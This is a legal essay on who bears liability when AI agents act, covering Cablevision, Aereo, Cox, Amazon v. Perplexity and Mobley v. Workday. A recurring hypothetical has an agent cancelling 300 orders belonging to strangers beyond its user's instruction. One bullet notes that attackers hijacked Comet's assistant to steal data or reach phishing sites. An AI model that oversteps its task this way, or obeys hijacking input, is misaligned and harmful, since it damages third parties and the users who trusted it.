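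The law professor Eric Goldman (2008), in *"DVR as a Service" Isn't Copyright Infringement*, welcomed the end of an odd legal distinction between a recorder sold as a device and one sold as a service, but noted that the court had to override a lot of precedent to end it. The same reasoning would treat local and cloud agents alike, which the August 2026 ruling on Perplexity's browser did not do.

The Second Circuit limited its ruling in two ways that matter for agents. It left open whether a company could contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even though someone else made the copy. It also declined to assume that a customer who makes a recording is the one who "performs" it on playback, because the statute defines the rights to copy and to perform differently. The answer to who acted can therefore depend on which right is at issue.

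Cablevision's server also temporarily stored a moment of every programme, whether or not anyone wanted to record it. Nobody disputed that Cablevision, rather than any customer, did this. Cablevision escaped liability only because no data lasted longer than 1.2 seconds, which was too short to count as a copy. An automatic process can therefore be the operator's own act if no customer ordered it.

### One antenna per customer

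The streaming company Aereo engineered its service specifically to take advantage of the *Cablevision* ruling, according to a press report quoted in Lerner and Rafert's *Lost in the Clouds* (2015). When a subscriber chose a programme that was on the air, Aereo's server assigned that person one of thousands of dime-sized antennas. The system saved a personal copy of the programme and streamed it to the subscriber a few seconds behind the broadcast. Two subscribers watching the same programme used separate antennas and separate copies. Aereo had no licence from the broadcasters, and argued that its subscribers, not Aereo, performed the programmes, each in private.

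The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo by six votes to three in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014). Justice Stephen Breyer conceded that the statute does not clearly distinguish a company that performs a work from one that supplies equipment, so he relied on the statute's history. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that early cable companies, which picked up broadcasts with large antennas and relayed them to homes, did not perform the programmes. Congress rewrote the law in 1976 largely to reverse those decisions. Because Aereo's service closely resembled cable television, the Court held that Aereo performed too. Unlike a cable system, Aereo's system did nothing until a subscriber clicked, but Breyer thought this difference, "invisible to subscriber and broadcaster alike", could not change the result.

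In his dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that direct liability usually depends on who selects the content. Netflix chooses the films it offers, while a copy shop's customers choose what to copy. Scalia compared Aereo to "a copy shop that provides its patrons with a library card", because subscribers "call all the shots". He did not think Aereo should necessarily escape liability, since the broadcasters had also brought secondary liability claims. He saw the volitional-conduct rule as a way to sort claims into direct and secondary liability. He also complained that the majority gave no test for deciding which other services were enough like cable.

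The majority called its holding limited. It left cloud computing and remote recorders for later cases, and accepted that a user's role in choosing content might well matter for other kinds of service. Brown (2015), in *Up in the Aereo*, asked whether the Court had eliminated the volitional-conduct requirement. The Ninth Circuit held in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017) that it had not, and continued to apply the requirement.

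The supplier with the cancelled orders could argue, much as Breyer did, that a cloud agent does the work of an outside bookkeeping firm, and that nobody would call such a firm an equipment supplier if one of its bookkeepers cancelled strangers' orders. But Breyer could point out that Congress had changed the law to reach cable companies, and there is no similar history for agents. *Aereo* is more useful as a warning about design. Aereo gave each subscriber a separate antenna and copy, and the Court still looked at the service as a whole. A vendor may gain just as little from giving each user a separate virtual machine.

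### A seller that kept helping

In *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007), RMG supplied ticket brokers with a program that bought tickets from Ticketmaster's site faster than ordinary customers could. That October, a federal judge in Los Angeles ordered RMG to stop providing the service and distributing the software, even if this put it out of business, according to eWeek's *Ticket Brokers Busted*. The order was a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant before trial to a party that is likely to win. The judge found Ticketmaster likely to succeed on claims of both direct and contributory copyright infringement, according to Internet Library's *Ticketmaster, LLC v. RMG Technologies, Inc., et al*.

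RMG could infringe directly, even though the brokers bought the tickets, partly because RMG had visited the site itself. According to the law firm Proskauer, Ticketmaster alleged that RMG breached the site's terms of use when it accessed the site to build the software. A browser copies each page it displays into the computer's memory, so a visit that the terms do not permit can infringe copyright. On that ground, RMG was liable for its own visits, whatever its customers did later.

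RMG may also have continued to help after it delivered the software. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Goldman says he has always understood that RMG relayed brokers' purchase requests through internet addresses associated with RMG, which made the requests harder to block. He suggests that a software provider may become the legally relevant actor once its help passes some undefined threshold. A cloud agent's vendor gives at least this much help, because every request leaves from its servers.

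However, Goldman also says the facts remain murky, so the case is weak authority for the idea that continuing help turns a seller into an actor. The Second Circuit thought Cablevision's continuing relationship with its customers was more relevant to secondary liability than to direct liability.

### When an instruction is not a button

None of these rulings would bind a court in the supplier's case, because that case is not about copyright. But the court would have to decide whether the firm or the vendor cancelled the 300 orders, and it could borrow the rulings' reasoning. That reasoning is hard to apply to an agent, because an agent chooses among many possible steps, while a record button has one effect, which the customer knows in advance.

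| Instruction | What the agent chooses | Nearest comparison | Likely actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel order 4417" | Which buttons to press | Customer pressing "record" | User |
| "Cancel our late orders" | Which orders count as late | Professor giving a job to copy shop staff | User for orders that are late; open to dispute for the rest |
| "Reconcile our orders with the supplier's" | Whether to cancel anything, and whose orders | Cablevision storing data that no customer had requested | Probably not the user; possibly the vendor |

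By the standard Scalia applied to Aereo, the firm's instruction is not enough for direct liability, even if, as the vendor would argue, the cancellations would not have happened without it. Scalia accepted that Aereo's running of its system was a cause in this sense and still thought it insufficient. The customer in *Cablevision* made the copy because she ordered a copy of a particular programme, whereas the firm never mentioned a cancellation.

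Even if the firm didn't cancel the orders, the vendor may not have either. Scalia's version of the rule requires conduct directed at the claimant's own material, and probably nobody at the vendor had heard of the supplier. Unlike Netflix, which chooses its films before anyone watches them, the vendor had no list of orders to cancel. It could add that its software, however complicated, is a machine and has no volition. If a court accepted these arguments as well as the firm's, it would have to conclude that nobody cancelled the orders.

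The rule produces this gap because it depends on machines doing what people tell them to do. The Second Circuit contrasted a person who decides to operate a copier with a system that simply obeys. An AI agent fits neither description, because it has no will that the law recognises but selects steps that no person specified.

A court could fill the gap by attributing the agent's selection to the company that runs the system, as everyone in *Cablevision* did with the temporary data. The Second Circuit did not have to defend that undisputed point, but it follows from the court's approach, because only the operator's conduct remains when no customer's command explains the act. A court could instead answer the question that *Cablevision* left open and hold the vendor directly liable because it contributed so much to the act. This route is less convincing because it assumes that somebody else performed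 the act, and here there is no obvious candidate.

The result could be different if the agent had shown the firm the 300 orders, said it was about to cancel them, and waited for the firm to click "confirm". That click would be much like pressing "record", because the firm would know its effect. The click would help the vendor much less if the agent had asked only whether to "apply changes".

### What remains if the user is the actor

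The Second Circuit defined direct infringement narrowly partly because it expected contributory liability, the main form of secondary liability in copyright, to protect copyright owners. Scalia made a similar assumption in *Aereo*. In March 2026 the Supreme Court greatly weakened that protection.

In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, music companies sued the internet provider Cox in 2018 over subscribers who illegally downloaded songs. Cox had kept serving some accounts after copyright owners repeatedly reported them. A jury awarded $1 billion, and a federal appeals court agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement because it had kept serving customers it knew would use the service to infringe.

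On 25 March 2026 all nine justices voted to reverse, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had joined Scalia's dissent in *Aereo*, wrote for seven of them. He held that contributory infringement requires intent, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough to prove it. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement, for example by promoting its service for that purpose, or that it offered a service tailored to infringement.

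Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected to this limit because earlier rulings had left room for other theories, such as aiding and abetting. They also warned that internet providers would have little reason to keep following the notice-and-takedown statute, because a safe harbour has little value to a company that faces no realistic risk of liability.

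Suppose users tell an agent to copy articles from behind a newspaper's paywall. If the law treats the users as the ones copying, the newspaper has no contributory claim against the vendor, however many complaints it sends, unless the vendor encouraged the copying or built the agent for it. Before *Cox*, a newspaper that couldn't show that the vendor did the copying could often rely on the vendor's knowledge of it instead. Now it may have no claim against the vendor, so who acted matters more than it did in 2008.

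Vicarious liability remains a separate doctrine in copyright. It applies when a company profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it doesn't know of the particular infringement. A vendor that can pause its agents would struggle to deny that it can supervise them. Whether it profits directly depends on how it charges. The appeals court found that Cox did not profit directly, because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A vendor that charges a flat subscription could make the same argument, but the argument would be weaker for one that charged for each article its agent retrieved.

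*Cox* is a copyright case, so it does not govern what the supplier must prove. Secondary liability would not help the supplier much anyway, because the firm ordered nothing wrongful.

### Did investors respond to *Cablevision*?

One argument for treating the customer as the actor is that it encourages investment in new services. The main evidence is a 2011 study by the Harvard economist Josh Lerner, *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies*, which examined venture investment in 243 cloud companies. The CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, commissioned the study.

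Lerner compared the United States with the European Union, where *Cablevision* had no legal force, before and after the August 2008 ruling. He measured cloud companies' share of all venture investment in information technology in each quarter from 2006 to 2010. The average share rose from about 3.2% to 6.4% in the United States and from about 1.2% to 1.8% in the EU. Lerner attributed the difference between these increases, about 2.6 percentage points, to *Cablevision*. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two shares would have risen by the same amount without the ruling.

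The effect came to about $730 million over two and a half years, and up to $1.3 billion in other versions of the calculation. Lerner also ran the same comparison on internet companies in general and found no similar increase, which counts against the idea that American technology was simply doing better.

The evidence is still thin. There are only 40 observations, one for each region and quarter, and the European companies received only about $7 million a quarter before the ruling, so a few deals could change their share noticeably. The financial crisis also worsened within weeks of the ruling. Actual investment in the American companies rose by about $54 million a quarter, or $540 million over the whole period, which is less than even the lowest estimate of the effect. The estimates therefore imply that investment would have fallen without *Cablevision*, which is possible in a financial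 crisis but can't be observed.

Lerner and Rafert, in a follow-up that the CCIA partly funded, added some support. Shares in 25 listed companies with cloud businesses rose by over 1% more than the market would predict in the two days around the ruling. They also reported that investment in French cloud companies declined relative to the rest of the EU after a French court ruled against a similar recording service. But their data show no such investment in France in the three years before the French ruling and a small amount afterwards, so investment there only grew more slowly than elsewhere in the EU. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether society gained overall, because they did not measure effects on the creation of new works.

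The results also differ by type of company. Lerner found that the effect was no longer statistically significant once he included companies that sell software and similar products as online services. In the follow-up, the effect was significant for companies that rent out storage and computing power, where customers might keep copyrighted files, but not for those that sell ready-made software online. An agent vendor rents out a computer and sells the software that works on it, so it resembles both groups.

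## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether the user or the vendor entered the website

Copyright cases depend on who made a copy, whereas the dispute under the CFAA is over who "accessed" a computer. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first case in which a federal appeals court had to decide this question for an AI agent. The agent was the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, the local agent that ordered printer paper in the earlier example. Amazon wanted to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts, even though the customers had let it in.

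### How the dispute began

Perplexity's first attempt at shopping on Amazon would have been easier to classify. Amazon's lawyer Kaba recounted in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) that in November 2024 a feature called "Buy with Pro" placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. As the account holder, Perplexity was clearly using Amazon's site. Amazon objected, partly because customers might have trouble returning goods bought on someone else's account. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled terms.

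Comet works through the customer's own account instead. Amazon noticed it in early August 2025. Browsers normally identify themselves to each site with a line of text called the user-agent string, and according to Amazon, Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer that its conditions of use require agents to identify themselves. He denied that Comet was "agentic", according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. On 19 August Amazon added a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon complained twice more to Perplexity's chief executive in September, and Kaba's letter followed on 31 October.

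Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and its Californian counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). In a public reply quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity said that Comet stores a customer's Amazon login only on the customer's device. It also accused Amazon of being "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier.

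### The injunction that relied on *Power Ventures*

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of password-protected Amazon accounts and to delete the data it had collected, according to Search Engine Land's *Court restricts Perplexity’s AI shopping bot from accessing Amazon*. She found that the agent entered those accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. She thought the question was close but that Amazon would probably win because of a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*.

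Power ran a website that gathered a person's activity on several social networks onto one page. With its users' consent, it also used Facebook to send messages advertising Power. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block Power, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. After Facebook refused, the users' consent was no longer enough.

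Amazon could point to similar facts: Perplexity had got round a block, Amazon had sent a cease-and-desist letter, and users had agreed to everything. Kaba had already quoted the warning in *Power Ventures* that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse once a site owner has revoked permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) said the injunction extended that case's principle to AI agents. The injunction never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold within days, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. Comet continued to shop on Amazon during the appeal.

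### Why the Ninth Circuit reversed

On 4 August 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel vacated the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out the five things that Amazon would have to prove against Perplexity:

1. It intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation.
3. It obtained information as a result.
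4. The computer was a "protected" one, which covers practically any computer connected to the internet.
5. The access caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Judge Chesney had focused on authorisation, but the panel considered only access. It interpreted access as entering a computer system or part of one, as the Supreme Court had in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

The panel first examined which machines had communicated with Amazon's. According to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The password and the cookie, a string of characters Amazon uses to recognise a logged-in customer, stay on the user's computer. The panel said this brief explained the system "most clearly", as the EFF later noted, and concluded that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

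Amazon also argued that Perplexity entered through the Assistant, because Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions on where to click, even if they never connected to Amazon's servers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout without making Apple the shopper. The panel sided with Perplexity, holding that the user enters Amazon's computers "with the help of the Assistant" and that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions do not "by themselves" amount to entry.

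The panel also concluded that the Assistant itself had not entered the website. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the panel read "whoever" as a person and treated the Assistant, "however advanced", as a tool.

This last step matters less than the attention it has received suggests. The definition of "whoever" that the panel cited includes companies, and a company can only enter a computer through a tool or an employee. Calling the Assistant a tool therefore rules it out as the one who entered, but doesn't show whether it was the user's tool or Perplexity's. The finding about the servers settled that question, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) also treats it as the decisive fact.

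The panel used the same finding to distinguish *Power Ventures*, where Power's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. The earlier court had also assumed that Power accessed Facebook, and had focused almost entirely on authorisation. The panel considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) a closer comparison. In that case, a trial judge declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user. The Assistant is more active than that extension because it clicks on things, but in both cases the company's servers had no contact with the site.

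The panel then applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied even though Amazon's suit was civil, because the CFAA uses the same words for crimes and civil claims. The panel reasoned that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, a customer who asked Comet to buy something could be guilty of helping Perplexity or conspiring with it. The panel did not think Congress had meant an anti-hacking law to reach so far.

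The panel's treatment of the California claim is less convincing. The CDAFA defines access more broadly than the CFAA does, to include instructing a computer or causing input to it. Perplexity's servers choose the click that the browser then sends to Amazon, which sounds much like causing input. The panel acknowledged the broader definition but held that the law still focuses on "the person accessing or causing the access", and that this person was the user. It did not need to say much about why selecting each step does not count as causing the access, and another court might want a fuller explanation.

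An injunction also requires evidence of harm that money could not repair. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not find a customer the best price or product, but the panel considered this argument weak and abstract. Amazon's security concerns did not persuade the panel either. The panel said that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

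### What the court left open and what Amazon did next

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two statutes, on the evidence available at the start of the case. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel did not rule on authorisation or the $5,000 loss. The panel also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether, on other facts, a vendor might control its agent "in such a way as to gain entry" to a site's servers. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

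A vendor that defeats a CFAA claim can still be liable for breaching a website's user agreement. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that collecting data from public LinkedIn profiles was probably not unauthorised access. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and according to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

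Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to restore the injunction, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint accuses Perplexity of misinforming the Ninth Circuit about what its servers did, and that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. The accusation is unproven, but if Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers did contact its own, the August ruling would lose its main factual support and the CFAA claim could revive as well.

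The contract theory is also difficult, because it needs a contract that binds Perplexity. Amazon's customers have accepted its conditions of use, and Perplexity presumably did too when it opened accounts for "Buy with Pro". But a court could doubt that Perplexity's acceptance covers what other people do with Comet a year later. Amazon may find it easier to argue that Perplexity led customers to break their own agreements, which is a tort claim of the kind the panel left open.

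### The same order from a cloud agent

If the user instead asks a cloud agent such as Muse for the same box of printer paper, much of the transaction stays the same, but the locations of the request and the login change.

| Fact | Comet's Assistant | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task | User | User |
| Whose servers pick each click | Vendor's | Vendor's |
| Which computer contacts the shop | User's | Vendor's |
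| Where the login is stored | User's device | Vendor's computer |
| Whether the user may enter the account | Yes | Yes |

These two changes affect the facts the panel relied on. Stockopedia reported that, at oral argument, Judge Eric Tung suggested the user could be seen as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. The key analogy fits a cloud agent well, because the login is stored on the vendor's computer, but it fits Comet poorly, because the password and the cookie never leave the user's device.

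The vendor could answer that the user is entering the website with a rented computer, much as Cablevision's customers made recordings on a machine in Cablevision's building. Some of the panel's reasoning would support this answer, since the agent is still a tool, the user still chose the task, and the rule of lenity still applies. A court could accept this and find that the user entered, but it would need a different reason from the Ninth Circuit's. Cooley warns that agents that do not use the customer's computer as a relay carry more risk, and WSGR Data Advisor advises vendors to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit.

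If the vendor entered the website, the next question is whether it was authorised to do so, which *Power Ventures* still governs in the Ninth Circuit. Amazon's dealings with Meta already resemble the early stages of that case. According to Constantin, Amazon asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September. Customers saw a notice that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" broke conditions they had agreed to. If Meta now disguised Muse to get past the block, Amazon could argue that Meta had done what Power did.

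Muse would still differ from Power in that it buys what its user wants, whereas Power's messages advertised Power. The court in *Power Ventures* gave little weight to the company's motive, since the lack of permission was enough. Amazon would also have to prove the other elements, including its losses. In its case against Perplexity, Amazon counted the cost of tracing Comet and building barriers against it as losses, and the Ninth Circuit has yet to decide whether those costs suffice in that case.

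### Three ways to decide who entered

The panel's test depends on which machine sent the request. Its great merit is that engineers can check the answer, at least when both sides are honest about their systems. A criminal statute should give people some warning of what it forbids, and "do not connect your servers to a site that has refused you" is fairly clear.

But the test has little to do with what a site owner might reasonably object to, since the vendor's system chooses the clicks in both designs. The test could also protect a vendor that deserves less sympathy than Perplexity. Suppose a local agent orders the paper and, while on the store's site, opens a thousand product pages so that the vendor can copy the prices into its own database. The user wanted only paper, but because every request leaves from the user's computer, a strict version of the test would treat the user as having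 made them all.

A test based on control would deal with that case better. Amazon argued for a similar test on appeal, and the panel left room for one by reserving the question of greater vendor control. It is hard to say how much control should be enough. If choosing the clicks were enough, almost every agent vendor would be entering every site its agents visit, and the panel has already held that sending instructions is not enough by itself. The test would have to require something more, such as starting a task that no user requested or steering purchases to shops that pay the vendor a commission. Commenting on McCarthy's account of the ruling, Goldman expects courts to look closely at what vendors do to help their users, and warns that an undefined line would bring inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

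Wu proposes that courts consider instead whose purpose the agent was serving. They would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's right to enter, wherever its server is. The site owner could rebut the presumption by showing that a particular access served the vendor's own ends. Wu takes this from agency law, where a person's authority to act for someone else covers the assigned task and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. An English court applied a similar idea in *Joel v. Morison* (1834), under which a master is liable for what a servant does on the master's business but not for what the servant does on an independent "frolic".

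Cases about human-run services give this approach some support. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for customers who had licences to them, although Oracle's terms prohibited the method. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate the CDAFA, because the customers were entitled to the materials and only the method broke Oracle's terms. On Wu's view, Comet's disguise matters no more than Rimini's tools did. Amazon's barrier rejected the software the customer had chosen, not the customer's password, and the disguised Comet still only did the customer's shopping.

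The three tests come apart as follows.

| What happens | Who entered, by location of the request | Who entered, by control | Whose errand it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet orders paper | User | Open to dispute | User's |
| A cloud agent orders the same paper | Probably the vendor | Open to dispute | User's |
| A local agent orders paper and copies prices for the vendor | User | Vendor, for the copying | User's for the order, vendor's for the copying |

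Wu's test gives the most sensible answers in the table, but it requires information that the site owner lacks. When Amazon receives a request for a product page, it cannot tell whether the user or the vendor wanted the information. Wu replies that the site owner can study the requests on its own servers and obtain the rest through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. This helps Amazon somewhat, but not a small shop that can't afford to sue just to find out whether it has a claim.

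Many errands will also serve both the user and the vendor. A vendor might complete the user's purchase and keep the screenshots to train its next model. Wu would attribute use of the session to the vendor once it goes beyond what the user's immediate command requires. Keeping the screenshots for training seems to meet that test, but the agent would have visited the shop anyway, and it is unclear whether a later use of the data can change who entered the site.

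The test is also little help when an agent makes a mistake. When the agent in the earlier example cancelled 300 orders belonging to strangers, it was no longer doing the firm's task, but it was not acting for the vendor either. Wu's exception would not apply, because it covers a vendor that exploits its user's access. The agent's entry would then be authorised only as far as the firm's own entry would have been, so the supplier would still face the same difficulties over authorisation and intent.

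The test is also in some tension with *Power Ventures*. Wu could explain the result, because Power was advertising itself. But the court reasoned that the users' permission was not enough after Facebook had refused, whereas Wu would let a vendor rely on the user's permission after such a refusal. A court in the Ninth Circuit would have to read *Power Ventures* narrowly to adopt the presumption for cloud agents.

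### Whether a site owner should be able to refuse

Behind the argument about access is a simpler disagreement over whether Amazon may choose which agents shop in its store. Amazon's spokesperson, quoted by Constantin, compared agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which she said operate openly and respect the wishes of the restaurants and airlines whose services they sell. Kaba's letter gives several reasons for wanting the same control:

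- Comet may miss the best price or delivery option, and does not offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way.
- Security researchers had shown that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant to steal data, or lead it to phishing sites.
- Amazon cannot manage these risks, or even discuss them with the vendor, if the agent conceals what it is.
- Each time Perplexity got round a barrier, Amazon had to pay for the investigation again.

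The complaint about prices is the weakest of these, since customers who dislike Comet's choices can stop using it. The complaint about concealment is stronger, because a shop might reasonably want extra confirmation before an agent spends a customer's money, and it can't ask for that if the agent looks like a person using Chrome. But if an agent identifies itself, the shop can also block it for worse reasons, such as protecting its advertising. Amazon has an interest in keeping customers with its own shopping assistant, Rufus.

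The EFF's brief focuses on that danger. In 2020 Facebook threatened the makers of the Friendly Social Browser, which changes how Facebook looks to its users, with liability under anti-hacking laws. The EFF argues that Amazon's theory would let sites forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind people use, because these also act on a page for the user. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a similar argument for journalists and researchers, who use automated tools to find out, for example, whether housing sites discriminate by race. The companies they investigate would want to block them. The brief points out that such tools mostly do what a person could do by hand, only faster.

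These are good reasons not to make it a crime to ignore a website's refusal, but weaker reasons to make Amazon deal with Comet. A screen reader helps a person read a page, whereas a shopping agent places an order that Amazon must fill and perhaps refund. The EFF also argued that, as in *hiQ*, there was no access barrier for Comet to bypass, because most Amazon pages are public. Product pages are public, but the injunction concerned password-protected accounts, and a user needs one to buy the printer paper.

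Amazon's position is also awkward for Amazon, whose "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites. Wu observes that a rule letting any site block any agent could not last when the big platforms both receive agents and send them out. Some companies are negotiating access instead. Shopify lets agents find products and pay through its own systems, and OpenAI and Stripe have published a standard under which the merchant remains the seller. Access contracts could also settle who bears the loss when an agent orders the wrong thing, which the CFAA cannot do.

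### Where the ruling leaves users

Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring its hacking claims against users, if they are the ones who entered its computers. The panel had worried about exposing users to liability as Perplexity's accomplices, but under its own answer, the users' access is the access that counts.

A CFAA claim against an ordinary Comet user would probably fail at the next element, because the user has an account and a valid password. In *Van Buren*, a police sergeant searched a licence-plate database in return for money, against his department's rules. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and had only misused it. A shopper who uses software Amazon forbids on her own account seems to be in much the same position. However, the Court left open whether limits in a contract can ever count under the CFAA, and her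 case would be weaker if Amazon closed her account and she found a way back in.

Contract claims are the more likely threat. The panel's footnote leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms against customers, and Amazon's notice to Muse users reminded them that they had agreed to those terms. Goldman thinks it would be bad if people had to study the terms of every site before sending an agent there. He also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon when it has stated its wishes so clearly, and he sees no easy way to reconcile the two concerns.

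Amazon has little reason to sue its own shoppers, who spend money there and whose individual breaches cost it almost nothing. Its terms allow it to close their accounts, but Wu found no sign in the record that it had closed any over use of the Assistant. A ruling that holds the user responsible may therefore leave a site owner with no one it wants to pursue, unless its contract and tort claims against the vendor succeed.

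## Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as its customer's legal agent

Employment law offers a way to hold a vendor liable even when its customer uses the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in San Francisco has allowed job applicants to sue Workday, a software vendor, over its allegedly discriminatory screening tools because it may have been the legal agent of the employers that used them. The employers can be liable as well. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

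### The claim against Workday

Workday sells employers a platform that collects, processes and screens job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and been rejected every time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) lists some of his allegations. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. His CV names Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, and his graduation year, from which software could infer his race and approximate age.

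Mobley sued in February 2023. His surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended this result, and mere awareness of a skewed result is not intent. The supplier with the 300 cancelled orders also had to show intent under several of its possible claims. Disparate impact claims don't require that, but few other areas of law have an equivalent.

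Workday denies the allegations. "Our technology looks only at job qualifications," the company said in a statement quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

### Why one theory failed and another survived

Mobley relies on three federal statutes that prohibit discrimination based on race, age and disability. They bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these statutes, filed a brief supporting Mobley. It argued that Workday was both an employment agency and the employers' agent, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

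In July 2024 Lin rejected the employment agency theory because screening people who have already applied is different from finding them. The statutes define an employment agency as a business that regularly "procures" workers for employers, and two of them also cover businesses that procure jobs for workers. Mobley had found the vacancies himself on sites such as LinkedIn before reaching Workday's platform.

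The agent theory survived because all three statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had read those words to cover an outside company to which an employer delegates one of its traditional functions. The Second Circuit did so in *Spirt* (1982), when it held a retirement benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. Lin reasoned that rejecting candidates is one of those traditional functions, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated it to Workday's tools. It made no difference that software did the work, because otherwise the administrator in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

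Workday relied on a Ninth Circuit decision that individual supervisors are not liable under two of these statutes. Lin answered that the earlier court wanted to protect people with limited resources from liability, and saw no need to sue a supervisor whom the employer could easily correct. Lin found that neither reason applied to Workday, because it is a large company and nobody had alleged that its customers tightly controlled its algorithms.

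Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt too, it seemed that nobody would be liable. Lin closed this gap by looking at which function the customer had handed over. The *Cablevision* reasoning leaves a similar gap when neither the customer nor the vendor "made" the cancellation.

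### Why a spreadsheet maker is not an agent

Most software vendors would fall outside the theory. Lin wrote that if an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program "is not participating in the determination of which employees to hire." An email provider that delivers the rejections is not an agent either. Workday's tools allegedly recommend some candidates and reject others, rather than just applying the employer's criteria by rote.

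The same product can fall on either side of this line. A recruiter who tells an AI agent to reject every applicant without a nursing licence is using it much like a spreadsheet. If she tells it to pick the ten best nurses, it has to decide what "best" means, and the vendor's position is closer to Workday's. The Amazon panel would call the agent a tool in both cases. Lin's test depends on what the customer left for the software to decide, so under it many AI agents would be treated like the second example.

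### Liable alongside the customer

A vendor that qualifies as an agent under these statutes is liable as an employer in its own right. The applicant doesn't have to first show that the employer did anything wrong. The employer also remains responsible for discrimination in any function it delegates to the vendor.

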